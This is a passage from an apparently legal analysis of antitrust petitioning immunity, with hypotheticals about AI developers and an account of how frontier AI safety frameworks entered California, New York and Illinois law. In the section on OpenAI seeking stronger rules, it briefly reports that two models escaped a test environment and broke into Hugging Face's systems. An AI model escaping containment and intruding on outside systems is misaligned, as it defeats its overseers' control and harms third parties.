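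If a developer filed 20 objections to permits for a rival's data centres, 18 of them baseless and two reasonable, the Ninth Circuit would look at the whole campaign, and the two reasonable objections would probably not protect it. In the First and Seventh Circuits, the rival could not call the whole series a sham because of those two, and would have to challenge the other 18 one by one.

The Ninth Circuit's approach better fits the harm that Douglas described. A company that objects to everything will occasionally be right, but the volume of its objections still exhausts its rival. The approach is riskier for a company with many real disputes, because a court might infer an abusive filing policy from a run of defeats. Patel would go further and have courts compare what a company could legitimately gain from its lawsuits with the harm they do to competition. That would revive something close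 to the comparison of stakes and costs that Thomas rejected for a single suit, but would apply it to a series of suits.

### Why lobbyists are rarely shams

The sham exception does little to help a company that has lost a fight in a legislature. Its opponents usually wanted the law, and after *Omni* wanting the law is enough to protect them, even if they also wanted to destroy a competitor.

The two-part test is also hard to apply to lobbying of legislatures. A judge can ask whether a lawsuit had a reasonable chance of success because courts apply existing law to facts. A legislature can pass any constitutional bill, for good reasons or bad, so there is seldom a standard for calling a proposal baseless. In *Allied Tube*, Brennan had also written that a successful effort to influence government "certainly cannot be characterized as a sham".

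An exception for sham lobbying still exists in principle, since Black was discussing a publicity campaign when he first described it. Two AI developers might announce a campaign to ban models whose weights anyone can download, but never draft a bill, find a sponsor or speak to a legislator. If their sales staff used the "coming ban" to frighten customers away from a rival that releases such models, the campaign would look like a sham. If the developers instead hired a lobbyist and obtained a committee hearing, a court would very likely treat the campaign as genuine, even if the bill never left committee.

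### Lying to a politician and lying to a judge

A liar usually wants the government to act on the lie, so deception does not fit easily within the sham exception. In *Noerr*, the Court tolerated the railroads' deception because it occurred in a political campaign. Justice Black noted that Congress had always been very cautious about regulating political conduct, and he thought using a business statute against unethical politics would defeat that caution. Another reason to tolerate deception is practical, since a court would struggle to show that one false statement produced a law when legislators hear from all sides and may vote for a bill for many reasons.

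Judges and officials who decide individual cases are supposed to find facts from evidence and apply a standard to them, and the law punishes witnesses who lie to them. The American Antitrust Institute cites a Ninth Circuit opinion observing that bodies that decide cases seldom have the time or resources to investigate for themselves and must rely on what the parties provide. Douglas wrote in *California Motor Transport* that politics may tolerate misrepresentations, but that they "are not immunized when used in the adjudicatory process".

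The misrepresentation exception rests mainly on that sentence, which is a weak foundation. Stewart pointed out at the time that nobody in the case had alleged misrepresentation. In the videodisc case, Thomas quoted the sentence in a footnote and expressly left open whether and how far a litigant's fraud could lead to antitrust liability.

Courts that accept the exception have had to define it themselves. The Seventh Circuit requires that the speaker knew the statement was false and that the statement changed the outcome. The proceeding must also be adjudicative, meaning it resembles a court case more than a debate over policy. To decide whether it is, the court considers what kind of authority the agency was exercising, how formally it found facts, and how exposed it was to political influence. The court also considers whether anyone testified under oath, and whether the agency had a free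 choice or applied definite standards that a court could review.

Rule-making falls between legislation and adjudication. An agency writing a general rule resembles a legislature because it chooses a policy for everyone. But it may depend on technical data that only the companies it regulates have, and it often knows less about that data than a judge knows about the evidence after a trial. The best-known dispute about deception in rule-making concerned gasoline.

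### Unocal and the cleaner gasoline

Around 1990, the California Air Resources Board was preparing a rule to require cleaner-burning gasoline. The oil company Unocal had studied how the properties of gasoline affect car emissions, and in December 1990 it applied for a patent on low-emission fuels based on that research.

Unocal also gave its results to the Board, because it wanted a rule that let refiners meet emissions limits flexibly. In August 1991 it told the Board that the data were non-proprietary and available to the public, but did not mention the patent application. The Board adopted its rule that November, and the fuel properties it specified overlapped heavily with those in Unocal's application. Unocal had made similar statements about its research to industry groups, and refiners spent billions of dollars altering their plants to comply.

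The patent office granted the patent in 1994, and Unocal announced it in January 1995, little more than a year before the refiners had to start selling the new gasoline. By then the refiners could not easily change their plants, and the Board could not easily change its rule. Unocal demanded royalties. When six large refiners challenged the patent in court, a jury upheld it and set damages at 5.75 cents per infringing gallon.

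The FTC brought a case against Unocal in March 2003, alleging that the company had obtained monopoly power by deceiving the Board and the industry. It estimated that the patents could cost consumers more than $500 million a year. An FTC administrative law judge dismissed the case that November. He thought the Board had acted like a legislature when it wrote the rule, so petitioning immunity covered whatever Unocal had told it.

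In July 2004 the five commissioners who head the agency reinstated the case. They rejected the view that all rule-making is political. In their view, a company that deliberately lied to a regulator could lose immunity if the regulator expected the truth, had to rely on the company for the facts and would have decided differently without the lie. They reasoned that a proceeding "fundamentally tainted by misrepresentation" (as quoted by the American Antitrust Institute) lacks the genuine character that the Supreme Court meant to protect.

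This was a ruling on the complaint, so the commissioners assumed the allegations were true and sent the case back for trial. The case settled before the administrative judge reached a new decision. Chevron was buying Unocal in 2005, and the two companies agreed to stop enforcing the patents and stop collecting royalties on them to resolve both the deception case and the FTC's concerns about the merger.

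The settlement gave the FTC almost everything it wanted, but it also kept the commissioners' reasoning from being reviewed by a court, and courts are free to reject it. The facts were also unusually good for the agency. Documents could show whether Unocal had applied for a patent, and Unocal was the only party that knew the answer. Few statements about the risks of a new technology are so easy to check. The FTC could also point to Unocal's statements to industry groups, which raised the separate problem of lies to private bodies, as in Amphastar's case.

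### Merck and the mumps vaccine

From 1967 until 2022, Merck was the only company licensed to sell a mumps vaccine in the United States. The vaccine contains live virus, which gradually dies in storage. In the late 1990s the FDA became concerned that by the end of its 24-month shelf life, the vaccine might contain less live virus than listed on its label. At the agency's suggestion, Merck began putting more virus into each dose.

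Doctors who bought the vaccine sued Merck in 2012, claiming that the larger dose had not solved the problem and that Merck had hidden this from the FDA. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold a mumps vaccine in Europe and had to show that its product was no worse than Merck's. According to the doctors, Merck feared that weakening the claims on its own label would make that easier. Merck allegedly ran a flawed study and used it to persuade the FDA to let it keep the claims. The doctors said this delayed GSK's vaccine by more than a decade and kept prices high. Every extra month without GSK was worth about $10 million in revenue to Merck. Merck denied wrongdoing, and nobody in the case argued that its vaccine was unsafe or ineffective.

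The trial judge let the antitrust claim continue, but the Third Circuit reversed him 2–1 in October 2024. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2024), in *In re Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation*, called some of the evidence "troubling" but found Merck immune because it had asked the FDA to approve the label and the FDA had done so. She held that Merck was immune even though it had been obliged to answer some of the agency's questions, because it used its answers to argue for the result it wanted. The doctors also could not treat Merck's omissions as separate private conduct, because anyone who petitions must decide what to include.

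The doctors argued that the petition was a sham because it relied on falsehoods. Under a Third Circuit precedent from 1999, a court disregards the facts that the petitioner allegedly misrepresented and asks whether the petition would be baseless without them. Montgomery-Reeves was willing to assume that Merck's petition would be. The doctors still lost on the second part of the test because they had conceded that the FDA's process itself did not injure them. Their complaint was about the approved label, the outcome Merck had sought.

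That reasoning follows closely from *Omni*, but it has the strange effect that a company can lose its immunity for lying to a regulator if it doesn't care about the decision, yet keeps its immunity if it lies to get a decision it wants and succeeds. A separate misrepresentation exception would avoid this, as the American Antitrust Institute argued, because courts could punish the lie without treating the company as indifferent to the outcome.

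The doctors had not asked for such an exception. Their brief said that the Third Circuit rejected it, so the majority held that they had given up the argument. Montgomery-Reeves added in a footnote that she read two of the court's 1999 decisions as rejecting it too. The Merck decision is non-precedential, so later Third Circuit panels need not follow it. They must follow the two 1999 decisions, but the meaning of those decisions is unsettled.

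Judge Patty Shwartz dissented. She counted eight federal circuits that had recognised or at least suggested a misrepresentation exception, and thought nothing in the Third Circuit's precedents ruled one out. She also thought the FDA had acted much like a court, because scientific experts had found the facts, unelected officials had made the decision, false statements to them were a crime, and a court could have reviewed any penalty they imposed. She would have let a jury decide whether Merck had knowingly deceived the agency. In February 2025 the full court refused to rehear the case, though Shwartz and two other judges voted to do so.

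The doctors, led by the Alabama clinic Chatom Primary Care, then took the case to the Supreme Court (No. 25-45). In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), they asked whether deceiving the government in an adjudicative proceeding is immune "so long as the deception succeeds".

Merck's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) gave the justices several reasons not to hear the case. Merck said the doctors had abandoned the argument in the lower courts, and that its own submissions were part of ordinary regulation, with no formal hearing or written findings. It also argued that the alleged falsehoods had made no difference, because the FDA left the label unchanged even after the doctors' own expert, a former head of the agency, presented the evidence in 2019 and urged it to act. Merck added that other laws deal with lies to regulators better than antitrust law does, and that at most two circuits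 had actually decided the question.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 October 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), so the Third Circuit's ruling in Merck's favour stands. But the refusal sets no precedent, and the justices may have thought only that this was the wrong case for deciding the issue.

It probably was. The doctors had disclaimed the argument they wanted to make, and the FDA's inaction gave Merck a good argument that its statements hadn't mattered. Both sides exaggerated their account of the disagreement among the circuits. Shwartz's count of eight includes passing remarks and decisions that predate the two-part test. Merck's count of two leaves out the First Circuit, which called the exception "well-established" in Amphastar's case, although that case involved alleged lies to a private body. Even Montgomery-Reeves accepted that several circuits appear to recognise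 the exception. A company that deceives an agency in an individual case faces a real antitrust risk in much of the country, but a much smaller one in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

### A lawsuit to delay a rival

These rules could apply to what AI developers do in court, before an agency or in the press. Suppose a large developer learns that a start-up will release a competing model in a week. The developer sues the start-up for stealing trade secrets and asks a judge to block the release. Its only evidence is that the start-up hired one of the developer's former engineers. An executive at the developer writes in an email, "We don't need to win, we need six months."

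The two-part test applies, so the email matters only if a court first finds the suit baseless. If the engineer had copied files before leaving, a reasonable company might expect to win, and the developer would be immune even if it only wanted delay. If the suit rests on the hiring alone, a court could well find it baseless. The email would then be excellent evidence that the developer wanted the burden of the lawsuit rather than a judgment, and the developer would probably lose its immunity.

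The start-up would still have to prove an antitrust violation, which might be harder. A developer that sues alone has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply. Under section 2, the start-up would need to show that the developer had monopoly power or a dangerous probability of getting it, which could be difficult because several strong companies compete to sell frontier models. If three of them had planned the lawsuit together, the start-up could use section 1 instead.

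The developer might also file a dozen complaints against the start-up with courts and regulators. In California, where many frontier developers have their headquarters, the Ninth Circuit would let the start-up challenge the complaints as a series. The start-up would have a good chance if nearly all the complaints failed and the developer had plainly not investigated them before filing.

### False test results for a regulator

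Suppose a state agency is writing a rule on how developers must stop their models from helping people make biological weapons. A developer submits test results showing that its filter blocked 98% of dangerous requests, though it knows the true figure was 71%. The agency writes a rule that in practice only this filter can meet, and a competitor with a different method has to leave the state or buy a licence.

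The sham exception would not help the competitor, because the developer wanted the rule and obtained it. The competitor would need the misrepresentation exception, and most courts that recognise it limit it to adjudicative proceedings. A rule that applies to every developer looks legislative, so the developer would probably keep its antitrust immunity.

*Unocal* gives the competitor its best chance, because the figure could be checked against the test records and the agency depended on the developer for it. The competitor would still have to persuade a court to adopt reasoning that no court has yet reviewed, and show that the agency would have written a different rule without the false figure. Its claim would be badly weakened if the agency learned the true figure and kept the rule anyway, as the claim against Merck was by the FDA's inaction.

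The answer could change if the agency used the same figure to decide one company's case. For instance, it might hold a hearing on whether a competitor's model meets a fixed safety standard, take sworn testimony and issue written findings that a court can review. A developer that changed the outcome by knowingly giving false results would probably lose its immunity in the Seventh or Ninth Circuit, but might well keep it in the Third. The exception would not cover an honest mistake in any circuit, because it requires a deliberate falsehood.

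The American Antitrust Institute (2024) proposed a test for such cases when it supported a rehearing for the doctors. A court would ask whether the company was petitioning officials at all, then whether it spoke in the political arena or in an adjudicatory process. If the process was adjudicatory, the court would ask whether the company made the statement or omission knowingly and whether doing so influenced the government. A developer could therefore be liable for deliberately leaving out the test runs that its filter failed. But the institute did not specify in its proposal whether rule-making is political or adjudicatory, and most technical AI standards are likely to be made through rule-making.

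A developer that falsifies data could still be prosecuted or lose the regulator's trust, even if petitioning immunity protects it from a claim for triple damages. Merck's own brief listed criminal statutes on false statements and obstruction among the better ways to deal with deception of a federal agency, and states have similar laws.

### Exaggerated danger in an op-ed

Finally, suppose a developer's chief executive writes in a newspaper that models with downloadable weights will cause a catastrophe within a year unless Congress requires a licence to release them. The company sells only closed models, and its own forecasters have told the executive that the chance of such a catastrophe is well under 1%.

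Under *Noerr*, the company is almost certainly immune. The article asks for a law, and neither the company's interest in that law nor the executive's lack of candour matters for antitrust purposes. If the article frightens away some of a rival's customers, that loss is incidental, as it was in *Noerr*. Even the circuits that accept a misrepresentation exception do not apply it to political petitioning. The exception would also be hard to apply to a prediction, since experts disagree widely about such risks and a court could hardly declare one forecast false.

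The same would be true of a speech at a rally or a meeting with a senator. Testimony to a congressional committee is also part of the political arena, although a witness who knowingly lies there may commit a crime.

The company would have much less protection if its sales staff told the rival's customers that the rival's model had failed a government safety test that never took place, because the staff would not be asking any official for anything. In *Omni*, the Supreme Court protected COA's lobbying but left Omni free to pursue its claims that COA had spread falsehoods about it and persuaded customers to break their contracts.

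## How have AI companies' safety frameworks entered state law?

Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Governments encouraged the practice by collecting promises that were not legally binding. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House to let outside experts test their models before release and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

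Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a binding law, SB 1047, in September 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. KQED reported that Anthropic's Amodei had "mixed feelings" because he feared that its precise tests would soon be out of date. Newsom then asked a group of academics and industry experts for recommendations, and a year later he signed a bill that let each company describe its own tests. New York and Illinois have since enacted close copies.

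### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to any frontier developer, defined as one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

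A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

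All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write, publish and follow a framework. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

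The laws differ mainly in how the states check and punish.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
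| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration and fees | None | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Of the laws' requirements, registration comes closest to controlling access to a market. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The company must list its owners, addresses and contacts in the statement, but it does not have to prove there that its models are safe. A company that fails to file faces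 a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is more demanding. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this a relatively modest check because the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own published commitments and does not judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

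Under all three laws, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. The developer can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. None of the laws sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, or specifies a test that every model must pass.

This matters for antitrust claims because companies are immune only for harm that a law causes. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would struggle to blame these statutes for driving it out of the market, because they don't require it to have a framework, auditor or disclosure statement, and their main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. If its customers insist on an expensive test that the large developers favour, SB 53 is not the reason, and the large developers could not use the law as a defence.

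### Existing practice and new duties

The laws' own findings are the best evidence that they build on company practice. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough. New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding.

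When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. In comments to the governor's working group earlier that year, Anthropic had cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of best practice that the group's draft already reflected.

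The clauses on thresholds and safeguards follow the basic design of that policy, in which tests for misuse and autonomy risks trigger stronger precautions. The clause on protecting unreleased weights has a counterpart in the White House promises of 2023, and the one on outside evaluators has counterparts in both sets of promises. The report due with each new model resembles the system cards developers already published, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. SB 53 lets a developer meet this requirement by putting the information in a system card.

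Other clauses go further. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it had misled customers. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies must also now report incidents to a state emergency office within a fixed time and send it regular summaries of internal risks. Illinois added the yearly audit and requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The two later laws also make large developers pay for their own supervision.

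The resemblance does not show that the companies wrote the laws. The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* lists three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. SB 53 then gave New York and Illinois a public model to copy. New York repealed its original RAISE text before it took effect and replaced it with one that repeats most of California's definitions and all ten framework subjects. New York made some small changes, such as requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, where California's law says "approaches". Illinois lawmakers followed the same template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

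Lawmakers thus copied a practice that companies had started for their own reasons, and some of those companies later asked for the law. Starting a practice and asking for a law have different legal consequences. Anthropic was petitioning when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but not when it published its policy in 2023. A developer that never contacted a legislator could rely only on the principle behind state action immunity.

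### What the companies asked California for

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also wanted the bill to make developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and to let regulators update the rules. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models.

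Anthropic wrote that without the law, competition might increasingly tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclose less. Rivals who promised each other not to compete in that way would need a defence under the rule of reason, but they can ask a legislature to forbid it without needing one. Amodei seems to have been aware that such requests attract suspicion. He welcomed the bill's distinction between large and small companies and told KQED, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

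OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its policy chief, Lehane (2025), asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and already had a federal agreement, so it would have qualified on both grounds. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily.

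The enacted law gives companies much less than that. California's emergency services office may let a developer follow a federal rule on incident reporting, but only if the rule is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The law has no such provision for the EU code. It does exempt small companies from the framework requirement, but Anthropic also supported that exemption, and the legislature itself said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. The letter therefore shows what OpenAI wanted, but not whether the letter changed the bill.

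Two trade groups, the CTA (which represents consumer technology companies) and Chamber of Progress, also lobbied against SB 53, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*.

### New York's missing audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a requirement for independent audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version has no audit requirement or whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than first proposed, but it keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

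The NYU centre attributes the removal of the audit requirement to "months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence". That is plausible, since technology companies had an interest in the outcome and other groups later fought the same provision in Illinois. But the centre does not name the companies or quote a request to remove the clause. Hochul may also have wanted a law that matched California's, which does not require audits either.

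Even if every developer in the country had jointly asked her to drop them, the request would have been immune from antitrust liability, because the immunity covers requests for weaker rules as fully as requests for stronger ones. In *Noerr* itself, the truckers sued over a veto that the railroads had campaigned for.

### Illinois, where the companies disagreed

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, as Fortune (2026) reported. This included cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill, while OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for it and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements",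 according to PPC Land. She said state laws could work if they led towards harmony with federal rules.

Both companies then testified for SB 315. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reports that OpenAI presented the bill as part of an effort to set one national standard for the most capable models. Trade groups opposed it, mainly because of the audits. TechNet, a technology industry association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established standards. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress also opposed it.

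Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The enacted law requires audits only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so his objection is weak for now. He argued more convincingly that companies that build on other developers' models could come under the definition of a frontier developer, and that $500 million would not remain a large sum in a fast-growing industry.

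Anthropic's part in the Illinois bill is better documented than any company's part in the other two laws. Lawmakers amended SB 315 in May after recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic. The amendments delayed the main deadline to 2028, clarified who could conduct an audit, added disclosure statements and fees, and made clear that the law created no new civil liability. Schweikert does not report which of the four asked for each change, and the fact that a delay would help Anthropic does not show that Anthropic asked for it.

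Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state AI laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, describes that opposition. Pritzker blamed federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reported. Yet two of the largest AI companies had supported the bill. Nine days after the signing, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised all three laws as "reverse federalism", in which states agree on safeguards while the federal government works towards a national standard.

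### From opposing SB 53 to asking for more

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A month before, two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

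Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" around established developers if they eventually applied to smaller ones. But he thought the safeguards might still be necessary. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb the costs of such requirements. A court would not need to decide whether OpenAI was seeking safety or an advantage over competitors, because its motive does not matter under *Pennington*.

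Google's and Meta's positions are harder to determine. Both have long belonged to NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but some members of a trade group may not have asked for the position it takes. Both companies openly opposed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed.

Industry money has gone to both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that prefers a national AI policy to separate state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acting personally. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Also in August 2025, Meta announced its own committee for California elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group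 that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### Publishing, drafting and writing to the governor

The companies did several different things on the way to these laws, and antitrust law does not treat them all alike.

A company that publishes its own framework is not petitioning, because it does not ask officials for anything. It acts alone, so it needs no immunity from section 1, and it is hard to see how describing its own safety tests would exclude a rival under section 2.

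The antitrust risk rises when a framework refers to what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This looks like a decision about how OpenAI would respond to the market, which any company may make. But if three developers each promised in their frameworks to hold back a model for as long as the other two did, a plaintiff could present those frameworks as an offer and two acceptances, much as the subscribers did with public statements in the 2026 slowdown lawsuit. State law would not excuse the promises, because SB 53 requires a company to publish its thresholds but not to make them depend on a rival's.

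Drafting a common text in an industry body can be petitioning, depending on what the companies do with the text. If lawyers for three developers write a bill and send it to a senator, their meetings are part of the request and the immunity should cover them. If the lawyers instead write a testing standard that the developers adopt and vote to apply to the industry, the developers have no immunity for the standard's effect on the market, like the steel companies in *Allied Tube*.

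Companies will be tempted to use one document as both a proposed law and a shared industry standard. They could reduce the antitrust risk by labelling the text as a proposed law, leaving each company free to ignore it until a legislature acts, and not certifying anyone's model against it. Even then, they would be unwise to discuss release dates at a meeting to draft a bill, because the immunity would not cover any agreement on those dates.

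The Seoul promises of 2024 were a different kind of common text. The British and South Korean governments organised them, and each company was to set its own thresholds, so a rival would struggle to show that the signatories had agreed on a limit. If they had agreed on one, the involvement of governments would not by itself protect them, just as it did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

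A joint letter asking a governor to sign or veto a bill is plainly petitioning. The signatories need antitrust immunity because they act together, and they have it whatever their motives. Lehane's letter to Newsom was from OpenAI alone, so section 1 would not have applied to it anyway. Signatories could still be liable for something they agreed alongside the letter. If five developers wrote that they would all withdraw their models from California until the governor vetoed a bill, the immunity would cover their request but not the withdrawal, which would be a boycott like that of the Washington defence lawyers.

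### Testimony, reports and campaign money

Testimony to a legislative committee is also petitioning. OpenAI and Anthropic would have been immune from antitrust liability even if they had planned their support for SB 315 together. The competitors who opposed it through TechNet or NetChoice were also immune. Even courts that recognise the misrepresentation exception do not apply it to statements made to legislatures.

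That protection becomes less certain once a law has passed and companies lobby the agencies that administer it. New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Illinois's emergency management agency must identify federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. A developer that tried to influence either decision would be petitioning. If it deliberately lied about technical facts that only it knew, a competitor could cite the FTC's reasoning in *Unocal*, though no court has adopted it for rule-making.

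A newer question is whether the immunity covers the reports that the three laws require. A developer that tells California about an escaped model is obeying the law and may not want the state to do anything. In the Merck case, the Third Circuit protected compulsory answers to a regulator, but only because Merck had used them to argue for the label it wanted. A bare incident report contains no such argument, so a court might well decide that it is not petitioning. Few companies would need the immunity for an honest report, and under all three laws a large enough developer could face a civil penalty for making a false statement in one.

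Funding a campaign is political activity, and competitors may do it together, subject to election law. This includes paying for advertisements for or against a bill and supporting candidates who promise to vote a certain way. Even if Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman both wanted Bores defeated because his law might cost them money, antitrust law would not apply. Since *Omni*, even bribery has been handled mainly under other laws.

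A lobbying campaign loses antitrust immunity if it is only a cover for interfering with a competitor's business. If a committee took $10 million from three developers to promote a safety bill but spent it on calls urging a rival's corporate customers to cancel, the developers could not defend the calls as lobbying.

### Telling customers that a rival is unsafe

A company that tells customers a competitor's model is dangerous is marketing its own product rather than petitioning the government. If it acts alone and tells the truth, it normally needs no antitrust immunity, because criticizing a rival's product is part of competition. If its claims are false, it can be sued for false advertising or defamation, and it might also face an antitrust claim if it has monopoly power.

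From 2028, the Illinois law will require each large developer to publish its auditor's report, including any material departure from the rules. These reports will give sales staff more information to use against competitors. If an auditor finds that one company skipped a biological weapons test it had promised to run, a rival may send that page to every hospital and bank considering the company's model, even if the rival lobbied for the audit requirement.

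Three rivals would run a legal risk if they agreed to do more. If they jointly pressed insurers not to cover any model whose developer received a critical audit, they would be organising a boycott, and a court would have to decide whether to condemn it outright or weigh its effects under the rule of reason. They could not blame Illinois for that developer's lost sales, because the state requires an audit and its publication but leaves customers free to buy from a company that did badly.

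## What if the law tells companies to follow industry practice?

A legislature can impose a duty on companies and let the industry decide what the duty requires. A shut-out rival then has trouble saying whether the state or the companies harmed it, because the companies set the standard and the statute makes it binding. Petitioning immunity covers the companies' request for such a statute. They may need state action immunity for their later conduct under the statute, and that immunity depends on what the state itself has authorised and supervises.

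### What the statutes leave open

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The bill does not define industry consensus or name a body that could declare one.

This matters little for now, because developers only have to describe an approach. A developer could probably comply by explaining why it rejects a practice that its competitors follow. Another clause encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practices in their reports on new models.

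Illinois went further in its audit law, which requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a related California bill. But few such standards exist for AI. The committee quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups that calls the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". Somebody has to write the standards before the audit duty begins in 2028. The self-regulatory body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would certify outside auditors, so its rules could become the generally accepted standards without a vote by any Illinois official.

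### Three ways to use a private standard

Companies are safest when legislators copy a fixed edition of a standard into law. If a statute requires developers to follow the 2026 edition of a testing standard, legislators can read that edition before they vote, and a later edition has no legal force until they vote again. Any harm the requirement causes then comes from the state's own act. But AI tests go out of date quickly, which was one of Amodei's worries about the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

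A statute can instead require companies to follow whichever edition of a standard is current. The law then stays up to date, but a private committee can change companies' legal duties by voting for a new text that no public official has approved. Courts in some states have refused to enforce such clauses because the clauses give lawmaking power to a private group. A reference to industry consensus is even less definite. There may be no text, so a regulator or judge would have to work out what the industry agrees on.

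California's SB 53 gives the state some control over a standard it did not write. If the state's emergency services office lets developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting, the office must withdraw that permission once the rule no longer meets the statute's conditions. A legislature could keep similar control over private standards by giving each new edition legal force only after an official approves it.

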